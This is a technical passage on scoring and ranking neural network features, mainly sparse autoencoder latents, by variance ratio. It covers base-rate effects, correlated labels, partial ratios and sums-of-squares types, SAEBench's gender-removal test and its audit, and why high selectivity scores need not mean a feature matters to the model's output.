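All features scored on one label in one dataset share a base rate, and McGrath and Meyer point out that r and d always give the same order when the base rate is fixed. The order can still change between two datasets with different base rates, because the within-class variance gives more weight to the more common class.

Suppose features A and B both have a gap of 2 between the class means. Feature A has a variance of 1 both inside and outside the class. Feature B has a variance of 4 inside the class and 0.2 outside it.

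| Base rate | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

At a base rate of 0.5, B's within-class variance is 2.1, about twice A's. At 0.05 it is 0.39, because 95 per cent of the texts are outside the class, where B hardly varies. The two features swap ranks at a base rate of about 0.21. The base rate does not affect the order if the ratio of the variance inside the class to the variance outside it is the same for every feature.

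B's lead at low base rates reflects a real advantage. Suppose the activations are normally distributed in each class, the base rate is 0.05, and we set each feature's threshold so that 60 per cent of the class lies above it. Then 99 per cent of the texts above B's threshold belong to the class, compared with 44 per cent for A. But A has the higher AUC at every base rate, 0.92 compared with 0.84 for B.

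Sparse autoencoder latents tend to resemble B. A latent for a rare class is zero on almost all other texts, so it has little variance there. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), 32 of 4,096 latents are active at a time, so the average latent is active on about 0.8 per cent of tokens. When a latent is active, its strength varies. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, reproduces this by keeping each feature at zero most of the time and otherwise drawing its value from a normal distribution cut off at zero.

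Within a class, a latent is often zero on some tokens and takes a wide range of positive values on others. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined latents for the first letter of a token. In the sparsest autoencoders of one common type, the main latents for a letter were active on only 9 to 70 per cent of the tokens starting with it. A latent can also be inactive on part of its class because a more specific latent is active there instead, which researchers call absorption. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a latent for tokens that start with S, which might be active on all but an arbitrary 5 per cent of them.

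If a latent has activation 1 on 60 per cent of the class and 0.2 per cent of other texts, its variance is 0.24 inside the class and 0.002 outside it, a ratio of 120. The ratio for feature B is 20.

The ranking of two latents from earlier sections reverses in the same way as French becomes rarer. The narrow latent is precise but misses most French texts, while the loose latent has many false alarms. When half the texts are French, the loose latent scores 0.091 and the narrow latent 0.053, but when 5 per cent are French, the loose latent scores 0.020 and the narrow latent 0.095. The narrow latent's score rises because it has no false alarms, which would increase with the share of non-French texts.

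Dense latents, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines as those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, can be exceptions to this pattern. Usually very few latents are active more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made up 10 per cent of the total in the most extreme autoencoder that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined. Like feature A, a dense latent may vary as much outside a class as inside it, so a change in base rate can easily reorder dense and sparse latents.

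*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that adding classifiers based on sparse latents to the available methods brought no improvement on average. In its experiments, between 5 and 95 per cent of the examples belonged to the class. Many labels of interest are much rarer than 5 per cent, so the result doesn't settle whether sparse latents are especially useful for detecting them.

### Equal weights and equal counts

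The most direct remedy is to compute the ratio as if the classes were equally common. Among N inputs, each member of a class with n members gets a weight of N/(2n), so both classes have the same total weight. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses these weights to train a classifier that distinguishes stable latents from unstable ones. For the variance ratio, the class means and variances are enough:

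balanced η² = (m₁ − m₀)² / [(m₁ − m₀)² + 2(V₁ + V₀)]

As before, the subscript 1 refers to the class and 0 to everything else. The balanced ratio is 0.50 for feature A and 0.32 for feature B at any base rate, and it ranks features in the same order as Fisher's discriminant ratio. It can be computed from the running totals in the previous section.

Neuroscientists often equalize the class counts instead, by leaving out trials. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) recorded 691 neurons in monkeys that judged whether two displays had the same number of dots. For each neuron and each aspect of the task, they computed omega squared in 100 subsamples with equal numbers of trials in every class and averaged the results. In *Asynchronous firing and off-states in working memory maintenance*, Mozumder, Wang and colleagues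 (2025) reduced the trials for each of eight locations to the number available for the location with the fewest.

Sometimes the imbalance does not matter. *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* compares neurons' activity when the subject looks left and right. The number of trials could be as unequal as 60 and 535. To balance such a case, the paper averages over ten subsets with 60 trials per side. The main results were the same as with all the trials.

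Equal counts make sense in these experiments because the number of usable trials depends on the design and on the animal's behavior, and has no meaning outside the laboratory. For a large set of latents, weighting takes less computation than subsampling and uses all the data at once. Each subsample is also small, so chance variance inflates its uncorrected ratio more, and averaging over subsamples doesn't remove that bias. Subsampling, however, works with any score, including average precision.

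Neither method can make up for a shortage of examples. A sample of 10,000 texts with 5 per cent in the class gives about as much statistical power as 1,900 texts split equally between members and non-members, calculated from McGrath and Meyer's formula for the loss of power. The balanced ratio also has a higher chance level, about 0.0025 for 100 class members among 10,000 texts, compared with 0.0001 for the ordinary ratio.

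A more serious problem is that equal weights can hide false alarms. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) makes this criticism of balanced accuracy, a classification score that also weights both classes equally. The balanced ratio ranks the loose latent above the narrow one even when only 5 per cent of texts are French, although about nine in ten of the texts that activate the loose latent are then not French.

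Rarity still lowers the score when a label with many classes is split into separate yes-or-no labels. If ten languages are equally common, each has a base rate of 0.1, and a latent with a d of 2 for one of them scores 0.26. Weighting the two classes of that yes-or-no label equally would raise the score to 0.50. Scores are comparable across the ten languages without reweighting because the languages are equally common. If their frequencies differed, the scores would be comparable only after reweighting.

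Average precision has a similar problem. Beattie and colleagues computed it for each class against all the others, then averaged the results with equal weight for each class. A feature unrelated to a class has an average precision close to that class's base rate, so rare classes still have a lower baseline. They counted classes with no examples as zero.

### Reporting a second score

A researcher can also keep the ordinary ratio and report another score beside it. McGrath and Meyer suggest reporting both r and d, since a disagreement between the two measures shows that the base rate matters.

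Cohen's d is less suitable for sparse latents, because the standard deviation in its denominator depends on the class sizes. This dependence is weak when the classes have similar variances. Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, give the example of the heights of American men and women. There, d could range from 1.93 to 2.08 and r from 0.71 to almost zero depending on the proportion of men in the sample, while the AUC stayed at 0.92. For feature B, however, d rises from 1.38 at a base rate of 0.5 to 3.20 at 0.05.

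The AUC doesn't have this problem, and Smithson lists insensitivity to base rates among its advantages in *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve*. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* repeated its search with a ranking by AUC to check that its conclusions did not depend on ranking by d. The selected latents had a mean d of 0.83, comparable to that of the set ranked by d. But the search required an AUC of at least 0.6. If a latent is never active outside the class, its AUC is 0.5 plus half the share of the class on which it is active. The requirement therefore excludes every such latent that is active on less than a fifth of the class.

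The AUC can also be too insensitive when a class is rare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores for judging whether a description fits a unit. One test removes half the labels of the correct concept at random, which should lower the score. Another makes the label too broad. Pearson correlation, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both tests. The AUC and the difference of means each failed at least one.

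Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts belong to a class, and a latent has activation 1 on exactly those texts. Removing the class label from half of them puts 50 texts that activate the latent among the 9,950 now outside the class. The variance ratio falls from 1 to 0.50, but the AUC falls only to 0.997, because those 50 texts are a tiny part of the comparison group. This difference is a good reason to use the AUC alongside the ratio and not in place of it.

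*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports four figures for each latent: its AUC, its lowest AUC in comparisons that control for nuisance variables, how often it is active, and how much more common the class is among the top 1 per cent of events by activation than among all events. For one type of event, the latent with the largest difference of means was dense and unselective, so it did not count as a detector.

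### When the base rate belongs in the score

Researchers sometimes want a measure that falls when a class is rare, as the ratio does. McGrath and Meyer describe a questionnaire on hopelessness given to psychiatric patients, of whom 1.3 per cent later died by suicide. The r was 0.077, while d was 0.73. Most patients with high scores did not die by suicide, so the questionnaire was poor at identifying those who would, but it was still a fairly good predictor for such a rare event. They also cite a textbook's example of smoking and lung cancer, which have a correlation of about 0.10 although smokers' risk is about 11 times that of non-smokers.

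For a latent that is either on or off, the variance ratio is close to precision times hit rate when both the class and the latent's activity are rare. The ratio is the square of the correlation between the class and the latent. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proved that this correlation approaches the square root of that product as the number of correctly rejected inputs grows.

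At a base rate of 1 per cent, the latent that is active on 60 per cent of the class and 0.2 per cent of other texts has a precision of 0.75 and a ratio of about 0.45. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, its precision falls to 0.23 and its ratio to about 0.14. The hit rate is 0.6 in both cases, but the score falls because most of the texts that activate the latent at the lower base rate come from outside the class. Anyone using the latent to search ordinary text would have to deal with those false alarms.

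The ordinary ratio is therefore right for asking how well a class accounts for a feature's activation in a particular population, provided the dataset has that population's base rate. The balanced ratio is better for comparing labels whose frequencies are an accident of how someone collected the data. If a dataset has the wrong base rate for the question, a researcher can follow McGrath and Meyer's advice for r and substitute the right one. With p as the base rate of interest,

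η² = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)² / [p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)² + pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀]

This assumes that the activations in each class have the same mean and variance in the new population. It also requires enough texts outside the class to estimate a low rate of false alarms. With 500 texts from the class and 500 others, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the others activates the example latent. If none does, the latent's projected ratio at a base rate of 0.1 per cent would be about 0.60 instead of 0.14.

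## Labels that are correlated with other attributes

Correcting for the base rate does not help when a class is correlated with another attribute. Suppose most of the French texts in a dataset are recipes and most of the other texts are not. A latent that is active on recipes in any language will then look like a latent for French.

The table describes 100 such texts. Each cell gives the number of texts and the mean activation of a recipe latent.

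| | Recipe | Not a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| French | 45 texts, mean 5 | 5 texts, mean 1 |
| Not French | 5 texts, mean 5 | 45 texts, mean 1 |

If the variance inside each cell is 1, the latent's ratio for the label "recipe" is 4/5, or 0.80. Its mean activation is 4.6 on French texts and 1.4 on the others, so the between-class variance for French is 2.56 out of a total of 5, a ratio of 0.51. The ratio for French is this high even though the latent's mean activation does not depend on the language once we know whether a text is a recipe.

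### How much of the score carries over

The two ratios have a simple relationship. If a feature's mean activation depends only on a yes-or-no label B, then its ratio for another yes-or-no label A is

η²(A) = r² × η²(B)

where r is the correlation between the two labels.

To see why, let d be the gap between the feature's means inside and outside class B. Let s be the share of inputs in A that belong to B, minus the share of inputs outside A that do. In the example, 90 per cent of French texts and 10 per cent of the others are recipes, so s is 0.8. The feature's means inside and outside A then differ by s × d. If p and q are the base rates of A and B, the between-class variance is p(1 − p)s²d² for A and q(1 − q)d² for B. The ratio of A's variance to B's is p(1 − p)s²/[q(1 − q)], which is the squared correlation of the labels because their covariance is p(1 − p)s.

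In the example, r is 0.8, and 0.64 × 0.80 gives 0.51 as before.

The ratio for B cannot exceed 1, so a feature of this kind cannot score above r² for A. A latent with a ratio clearly above 0.64 for French in this dataset must respond to something besides recipes. If the correlation were only 0.3, the limit would be 0.09, still higher than the 0.053 of the narrow latent in earlier sections that is active only on French texts. For labels with more than two classes, the share of the ratio for B that carries over to A also depends on which classes of B the feature distinguishes.

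*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* has a real example from a set of everyday photographs, where the latent that best matched the label "sports ball" seems to respond to tennis. The four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes, but one had neither a visible ball nor the label. A latent matched to birds with orange upperparts had a similar problem, since three of its four top images showed birds that were orange underneath.

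### Comparing like with like

The statistical remedy is to compare French with non-French texts separately among recipes and among other texts:

1. Among the recipes, subtract the mean activation of the non-French texts from that of the French ones. Do the same among the texts that are not recipes.
2. Average the two gaps. The weight of each gap is n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of French and non-French texts in the comparison. Here both weights are 45 × 5/50, or 4.5.
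3. Square the average gap and multiply it by the sum of the weights, which is 9. The result is the sum of squares that only the French label explains.
4. Divide by the total sum of squares to get the unique share. To get the partial ratio, divide instead by the result of step 3 plus the sum of squares inside the four cells.

For the recipe latent, both gaps are zero, so its unique share and partial ratio are also zero. A true French latent, with a mean of 5 on French texts and 1 on the rest, has a gap of 4 in both comparisons. Its unique sum of squares is 9 × 16, or 144. The total sum of squares is 500, of which 100 is within the cells, so the unique share is 144/500, or 0.29, and the partial ratio is 144/(144 + 100), or 0.59.

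A regression gives the same result. With only the recipe label as a predictor, the squared errors for the French latent add up to 244. Adding the French label lowers the sum by 144, to 100. The partial ratio, 144/244, is therefore the share of the remaining variance that the French label explains once the recipe label is accounted for.

The next table shows the results of these steps for two more latents. The additive latent gains 2 if a text is French and another 2 if it is a recipe. The opposing latent gains 2 if a text is French and loses 2 if it is a recipe. The variance inside each cell is again 1.

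| Latent | Ratio for French | Unique share | Partial ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Additive | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Opposing | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

A correlated attribute can also hide a feature, as the opposing latent shows. Most French texts are recipes, so its two effects nearly cancel in the ordinary ratio.

The unique share is hard to interpret on its own. The French latent responds only to French, yet its unique share is only 0.29, because the correlation between the labels multiplies its ratio of 0.80 by 1 − r², or 0.36. The partial ratio falls less because its denominator leaves out the variance that the recipe label can explain. Both estimates depend heavily on the ten texts in the small cells. These 100 texts give an estimate of the separate effect of French that is about as precise as 36 texts would give if the two labels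 were uncorrelated.

### The order of entry

Statistical software often offers three ways of dividing the sum of squares, called types I, II and III. For the additive latent, the two labels together explain 360 of the total sum of squares of 460.

With type I sums of squares, the labels enter the model one at a time, and each label's sum of squares measures the variation it explains beyond the labels already entered. If French enters first, its sum of squares is 324 and the recipe label's is 36, and these values swap if the recipe label enters first. French therefore explains either 0.70 or 0.08 of the variance, depending only on the order in which the labels are listed.

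With type II, each label's sum of squares is the variation it explains beyond what the other label explains, which is 36 for both. The remaining 288 is assigned to neither, because we cannot tell from the data which label is responsible for it. The four steps above give the type II result.

Type III also adjusts each label for the interaction, or how much the gap between French and non-French texts differs between recipes and other texts. In effect, it gives the two gaps equal weight. Types II and III agree on the table of 100 texts because type II happens to weight the gaps equally there too. Suppose instead that there are 45 French recipes, 5 other French texts, 15 non-French recipes and 35 other non-French texts, and that a latent has a gap of 4 between French and non-French recipes and no gap in other texts. Type II gives more weight to the recipes, where the comparison is more precise,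 so the average gap is 2.9 under type II and 2 under type III. The sums of squares are about 130 for type II and 50 for type III.

All three types give identical results when the cells are equal in size, as Navarro and Foxcroft explain in their statistics textbook. When cell sizes differ, Smith and Cribbie (2017), in *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data*, recommend type II for the effects of individual labels. If there is no interaction, type II tests a meaningful hypothesis and has the most statistical power. The main argument for type III, given in IBM's software documentation page *Sum of Squares*, is that the result does not depend on how many inputs happen to be in each cell. That could matter when comparing rankings from two datasets. It is easy to use type I by accident in the programming language R, because the basic anova function always uses it, as the tutorial *A3. ANOVA Types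 (I, II, III)* warns.

In their study of the monkey prefrontal cortex, Watanabe and colleagues used type II sums of squares to compute partial omega squared, the partial ratio with a correction for chance:

partial ω² = [SS − df × MSE] / [SS + (N − df) × MSE]

SS is the label's type II sum of squares and df is its number of classes minus one. MSE is the mean squared error within groups, and N is the number of trials. For the French latent, the formula gives 0.58 instead of 0.59.

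The monkeys did the location-memory task either on its own or while also watching for a change of color. The numbers of trials were unequal, with one monkey averaging 143 correct trials per session on the single task and 176 on the double task. The team calculated separate scores for location, task and their interaction. The interaction was important because some neurons distinguished the locations much better during the single task than during the double task, while others did the opposite. In another experiment with three labels, the team left the three-way interaction out of the model because there were too few trials to estimate it.

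### Where adjustment fails

Adjusting for a correlated label requires texts with every combination of the two labels. If all the French texts were recipes and no others were, the two labels would be identical, and no calculation could separate them. The problem is easier to miss when only one combination is absent. If there are no non-French recipes, French and non-French texts can be compared only among texts that are not recipes. A regression will still produce a partial ratio, but it assumes that the difference would be the same among recipes.

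Empty cells are common when there are many attributes or some are rare. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 cells. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) paired features in artificial data and kept a pair only if each of the four cells had at least 100 of 60,000 samples. Attempted pairs that included the rarest features never met this minimum.

The partial ratio can adjust only for attributes that were recorded. If the recipe latent actually responds to numbered lists, adjusting for topic removes only part of the problem. Adjusting for an attribute with label errors is also incomplete. If the recipe label is wrong for a random tenth of the texts in the original example, the recipe latent's partial ratio for French is 0.23 instead of 0, nearly as high as the additive latent's. Such errors are realistic. Among the four bird photographs that most activated the latents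 matched to "striped breast", one was clearly mislabeled and another showed the stripes only in part.

A partial ratio can also fail to show that a latent responds to a combination of attributes. Suppose a latent has a mean of 5 on French recipes and 1 on everything else. Its partial ratio for French is 0.26, the same as for the additive latent, which responds to French in all texts. The four cell means differ between the two latents, so it makes sense to print them for every feature near the top of a ranking.

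Adjustment can remove too much. Adjusting the French label for the presence of accented letters will lower the score of a good French latent, because accents are part of what makes text look French. Deciding which attributes to adjust for requires a judgement about what the label means.

### Balanced and matched examples

A balanced dataset makes most of these adjustments unnecessary. With 25 texts in each of the four cells, the labels are uncorrelated. The recipe latent then scores 0 for French, and the French latent scores 0.80.

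Discarding texts to achieve this balance loses information. The smallest cells in the original example have five texts, so a balanced subset has only 20, while adjustment gives as much information as 36 balanced texts. Collecting more French texts that are not recipes, and more recipes in other languages, is much more useful. Another 100 texts from the original source would add only about ten texts of these two kinds.

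Matching can deal with many attributes at once, including some that nobody has named, whereas balancing deals with one or two known attributes. With parallel translations, like those in the studies of language latents, a researcher can treat each English text and its French translation as one class of a second label. Adjusting for this label removes everything the two texts share, including their subject.

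Suppose a latent's activation is 1 higher in French, with a variance of 4 between subjects and a further random variance of 0.25. The ordinary ratio for French is 0.25/4.5, or 0.06. With matched pairs, the partial omega squared is about 0.50, because it excludes the variation between subjects. The correction for chance is essential here because every pair is a separate class, so the pair means absorb half of the random variance and the uncorrected partial ratio would be about 0.67.

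Matching cannot remove differences that always accompany the label. A French translation tends to be longer than its English original and has different punctuation, so a latent that detects apostrophes could still score well.

### Editing one attribute at a time

The strictest design changes only one attribute. This is fairly easy for some properties of text, such as the gender of the pronouns in a biography, but much harder for photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the June 2026 study with the tennis latent, used an image generator to do this.

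For birds, the generator received a photograph and a reference picture of the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast, and was instructed to change that attribute while preserving the bird's identity, pose and background. For everyday scenes, it removed every instance of one kind of object. After checks by software and people, the final sets had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

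The team used ordinary photographs to match each attribute with up to three latents, treating each latent as on or off and choosing the combination that best reproduced the labels. They then compared the matched latents before and after each edit. A before-and-after pair counted as +1 if at least one latent for the new attribute was on after the edit and none had been on before, and as −1 if the reverse happened. The final score for birds is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones, so a perfect set of latents would score 2. The scenes involve only removals, so their highest possible score is 1.

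Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero, while trained autoencoders scored clearly higher. But a good match with the labels did not guarantee a good response to the edits. In one common type of autoencoder trained on birds, the match improved as the number of latents grew from 128 to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across the autoencoders trained on scenes, better one-latent matches tended to go with worse responses to removing an object. These matches used the F1 score, not the variance ratio, but any score computed from ordinary photographs has the same weakness. A tennis latent can match "sports ball" very well and still stay active after the ball is removed, because the court and racket are still there.

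The study also checked whether editing one attribute changed the latents matched to others. On average, the latents matched to an unedited attribute switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. The study calls these rates low, but the rate for birds is not negligible for edits that should affect a single attribute. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since "yellow head" and "yellow throat" could both match a latent for yellow. Imperfect edits probably contribute as well. In a blind check, people rejected about 11 per cent of the bird pairs that the software had accepted. Every pair of scenes in the final set passed a human check, which may partly explain the lower rate for scenes.

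To apply the same method to a ranking, one would run the twenty latents with the highest ratios on a few hundred edited pairs. This needs far fewer inputs than the ranking itself.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*SAEBench* deliberately uses correlated labels to test whether an autoencoder has separate latents for separate concepts. One of its tests starts with short biographies of male professors and female nurses. A simple classifier trained on these biographies to distinguish the professions can rely on gender, profession or both, because the examples include no female professors or male nurses.

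The test then finds the latents that contribute most to a separate classifier for gender and sets them to zero. If they carry gender and nothing else, the profession classifier should improve on a balanced set with all four combinations. The score is the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

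If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent and an unbiased classifier reaches 95 per cent, the score is 10/25, or 0.40. The benchmark repeats the test with three other pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. For the product categories, the distracting attribute is whether a review is positive or negative.

The biased classifier has to use gender to some extent, or there is nothing to remove. On the balanced set, female professors and male nurses make up half the examples, and any answer for them is right about either the profession or the gender but not both. The classifier's accuracies for profession and gender therefore cannot average more than 75 per cent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), which used an earlier version of the test, found that whether the classifier relied more on profession or gender depended on the language model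 and the training settings. With large training batches on Gemma 2 2B, the classifier's accuracy for gender fell below 55 per cent, close to guessing.

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of the benchmark and advised researchers to stop using this score. Random noise is not the main problem. Chanin ran the test five times on the same autoencoder, removing ten latents each time, and the score averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008. With one run each, two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be reliable, or by about 0.09 when 500 latents are removed.

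More seriously, the score often doesn't reflect an autoencoder's quality. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and measured how closely their latents matched those features. With ten latents removed, the rank correlation between the score and this measure was 0.65. It fell to −0.15 with 100 removed and −0.64 with 500, where better autoencoders tended to score worse. Even with ten removed, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because the test removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect autoencoder might need only one latent for the distracting attribute, so the other nine removed would represent something else.

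On three variations of the artificial data, the correlation with ten latents removed ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each figure comes from only five trained autoencoders, so some of the spread may be due to chance. But on Gemma 2 2B, the score also fell during training for two of four autoencoders with ten latents removed, and for all four with 500 removed. Taken at face value, this would mean training made those autoencoders worse.

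The test can still detect a badly broken autoencoder. When Chanin shuffled the directions that the latents multiply, the score dropped from 0.208 to about zero. A benchmark that trains small classifiers on the latents didn't detect the change, because it depends only on when latents are active. The variance ratio wouldn't detect it either. But the score is unreliable for comparing autoencoders that work reasonably well, which is what most researchers want to do. Some researchers still use it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (August 2026), for example, treats a higher score as the sign of a better autoencoder.

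Chanin's criticisms do not apply to the balanced set of biographies, which is useful for ranking latents directly. The set has equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a latent whose mean depends only on gender has a ratio of zero for profession. The ratio can be calculated without using a classifier or removing latents.

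## Whether highly ranked features matter to the network's output

With the balanced biographies, a researcher could find a latent that follows profession and ignores gender. The model might still do nothing with it.

A ratio of 0.9 for French is evidence that a latent carries information about the language, but not that the model uses the latent when it writes French or that changing the latent would change what the model writes. This is because the ratio depends only on the latent's activations and the labels. If someone gave all the later layers random weights, the model would produce gibberish, but every ratio would stay the same.

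Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, have a similar problem. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a test in which many of these maps hardly changed after researchers randomized the network's weights. The maps probably looked sensible because they traced edges, which people notice in any picture.

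Intervening on a feature also does not always reveal whether the network uses it. If a feature has an exact copy elsewhere in the network, switching off either one may not change the output, even though the network uses both. Steering strongly along a latent's direction can change the output on texts where the latent is normally inactive, so a successful result does not show that the network uses the latent when it is not being steered.

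### Ablating selective units

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter by setting units to zero one at a time (ablation) and recording how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose on test images. They did this in a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network trained on photographs in a thousand classes (ImageNet).

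On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity index and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095, and ablating many highly selective units had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less than unselective ones. On ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

Nearly all of the negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage on CIFAR-10 came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Depth may explain part of the correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while ablations did more damage in early layers. Pooling the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer.

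Morcos and colleagues did not compute the variance ratio, but they repeated the analysis with mutual information. This is more relevant to the ratio than the index results are, because mutual information and the ratio can both be high for a feature that distinguishes many classes. Mutual information seemed to have some relationship with damage in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, but it was generally a poor predictor. The ratio would probably have predicted damage poorly too, though the figures of 0.095 and −0.428 apply only to the index.

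Average loss is also not very sensitive to the ablation of a selective unit. With a thousand equally common classes, ablating a unit that matters to only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In a 2018 study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, ablating selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always the class that the unit favored. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to hide the drop in overall accuracy.

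### Duplicate features

Ablating one unit at a time can miss information that the network uses. For example, suppose three units each have activation 1 on French texts and 0 on all others, and the next layer outputs "French" if their average exceeds 0.5. All three units have a ratio of 1. Setting one to zero leaves the average at 0.67 on French texts, so no output changes. Setting two to zero lowers it to 0.33, and the network misclassifies every French text.

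Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout, a training method that switches off random units, could lead a network to copy information into several directions, since the copies would limit the effect of losing any one unit.

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that duplicate units could explain why ablation studies disagree. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), for instance, confirmed that ablating single selective units does little, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they ablated units cumulatively. If ablating a single unit changes nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information that unit carries.

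### Training for and against selectivity

To avoid relying on ablation, Leavitt and Morcos controlled how selective the units became during training. They added a term to the loss that the network learns to reduce:

loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity index

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The experiment left out the output layer, which has to be selective in a classifier, and used 20 trained networks for each setting.

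For an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, an α of −1 lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. An α of −3 lowered the index to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as without the extra term. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25 per cent at an α of 5. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, discouraging selectivity could reduce the average index by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Bringing the index almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

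These results apply only partly to the variance ratio, because a network could lower the index by adding a constant to its activations, which would not lower any feature's variance ratio.

Two of Leavitt and Morcos's checks suggest that the networks did more than this. Precision among the top activations, which adding a constant cannot change, fell along with the index. They also searched for the combinations of units with the highest index, after subtracting each combination's lowest value. This maximum also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. A network that classifies accurately has to separate the classes somewhere, so features with high ratios probably remained near the output.

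Selective units seem to matter more at the start of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a 50-layer network through 90 passes over ImageNet. The selectivity index rose sharply during the first pass, then fell in the early and middle layers over the next few passes. Ablating the most selective units in these layers did more damage early in training than later.

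Ranadive and colleagues then discouraged selectivity in the early and middle layers with an α of −20. The network ended up clearly less accurate if they started before the first pass, but did almost as well as a normal network if they started at any point after it. They speculate that early selective units provide a crude shortcut, which later layers use until the network learns something better.

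Even early in training, ablating random units in the early and middle layers did more damage than ablating selective ones. In the last group of layers, ablating selective units did more damage throughout training. Highly ranked units from the middle of a trained image classifier may therefore include some that the network no longer needs, while those near the output are more likely to matter. All this evidence uses the selectivity index, and none of these studies tested whether the variance ratio shows the same pattern.

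### Features that are informative only together

The opposite error is to dismiss a feature because its ratio is low. Suppose two latents are each active on half of all texts, and a text is French exactly when one of them is active and the other isn't. Each latent is active on half of the French texts and half of the others, so both have a ratio of zero, even though together they identify French perfectly.

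A feature can also matter by cancelling noise. Suppose one unit's activation is the French label (0 or 1) plus noise with a variance of 2, and another unit contains only that noise. If the classes are equally common, the first unit's ratio is 0.25/2.25, or 0.11, and the noise unit's is zero. If the next layer subtracts the noise unit from the first, the result has a ratio of 1. A ranking would put the noise unit at the bottom, but ablating it would make the network worse at recognizing French.

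Less extreme versions are probably more common. Suppose 100 independent units have normally distributed activations, and each unit's means for two equally common classes are 0.3 within-class standard deviations apart. Each unit has a ratio of 0.022, and guessing the class from one unit is right about 56 per cent of the time. The average of the units has a ratio of 0.69, and guessing from it is right about 93 per cent of the time. Morcos and colleagues cite several brain studies in which researchers accurately decoded a task from neurons that were barely selective individually.

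### What observed activations leave open

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen proved a more general limit that applies to any score computed from activations and outputs on ordinary texts, however much data is used.

Here is a small example of the argument. A network's output depends on two activations. In every text we observe, the second activation is 3, while the first is 0, 1 or 2 and the output equals it. Two formulas fit these observations perfectly:

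output = first activation

output = first activation + 5 × (second activation − 3)

Setting the second activation to 0 has no effect under the first formula but lowers the output by 15 under the other. We can't determine which formula is right from correlations, class means or variance ratios, because both formulas give the same output on every text we have seen.

In general, the observed texts vary along only some directions in activation space. If an intervention moves the activations even partly along one of the other directions, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. The proof assumes that adding a linear function to a possible network gives another possible network, as in the example.

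In Guo and colleagues' experiments, prompts with the same task, answer and length formed groups of at most eleven. Eleven prompts can vary along at most ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. A ranking based on many thousands of texts would cover more directions, but its scores could still mislead readers about the effects of interventions for three other reasons.

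A straight line fitted across many texts can have a different slope from the network's response near any particular text. Activations also move together. If two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second, both have the same correlation with the output, but changing the first does nothing. Finally, ablation changes an activation by different amounts on different texts. Suppose a latent has activation 10 on one text in ten and 0 on the rest, and the output rises by 1 per unit of activation on those texts but doesn't depend on the latent elsewhere. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 1 on average, but multiplying its average activation, 1, by the average sensitivity, 0.1, predicts a drop of only 0.1.

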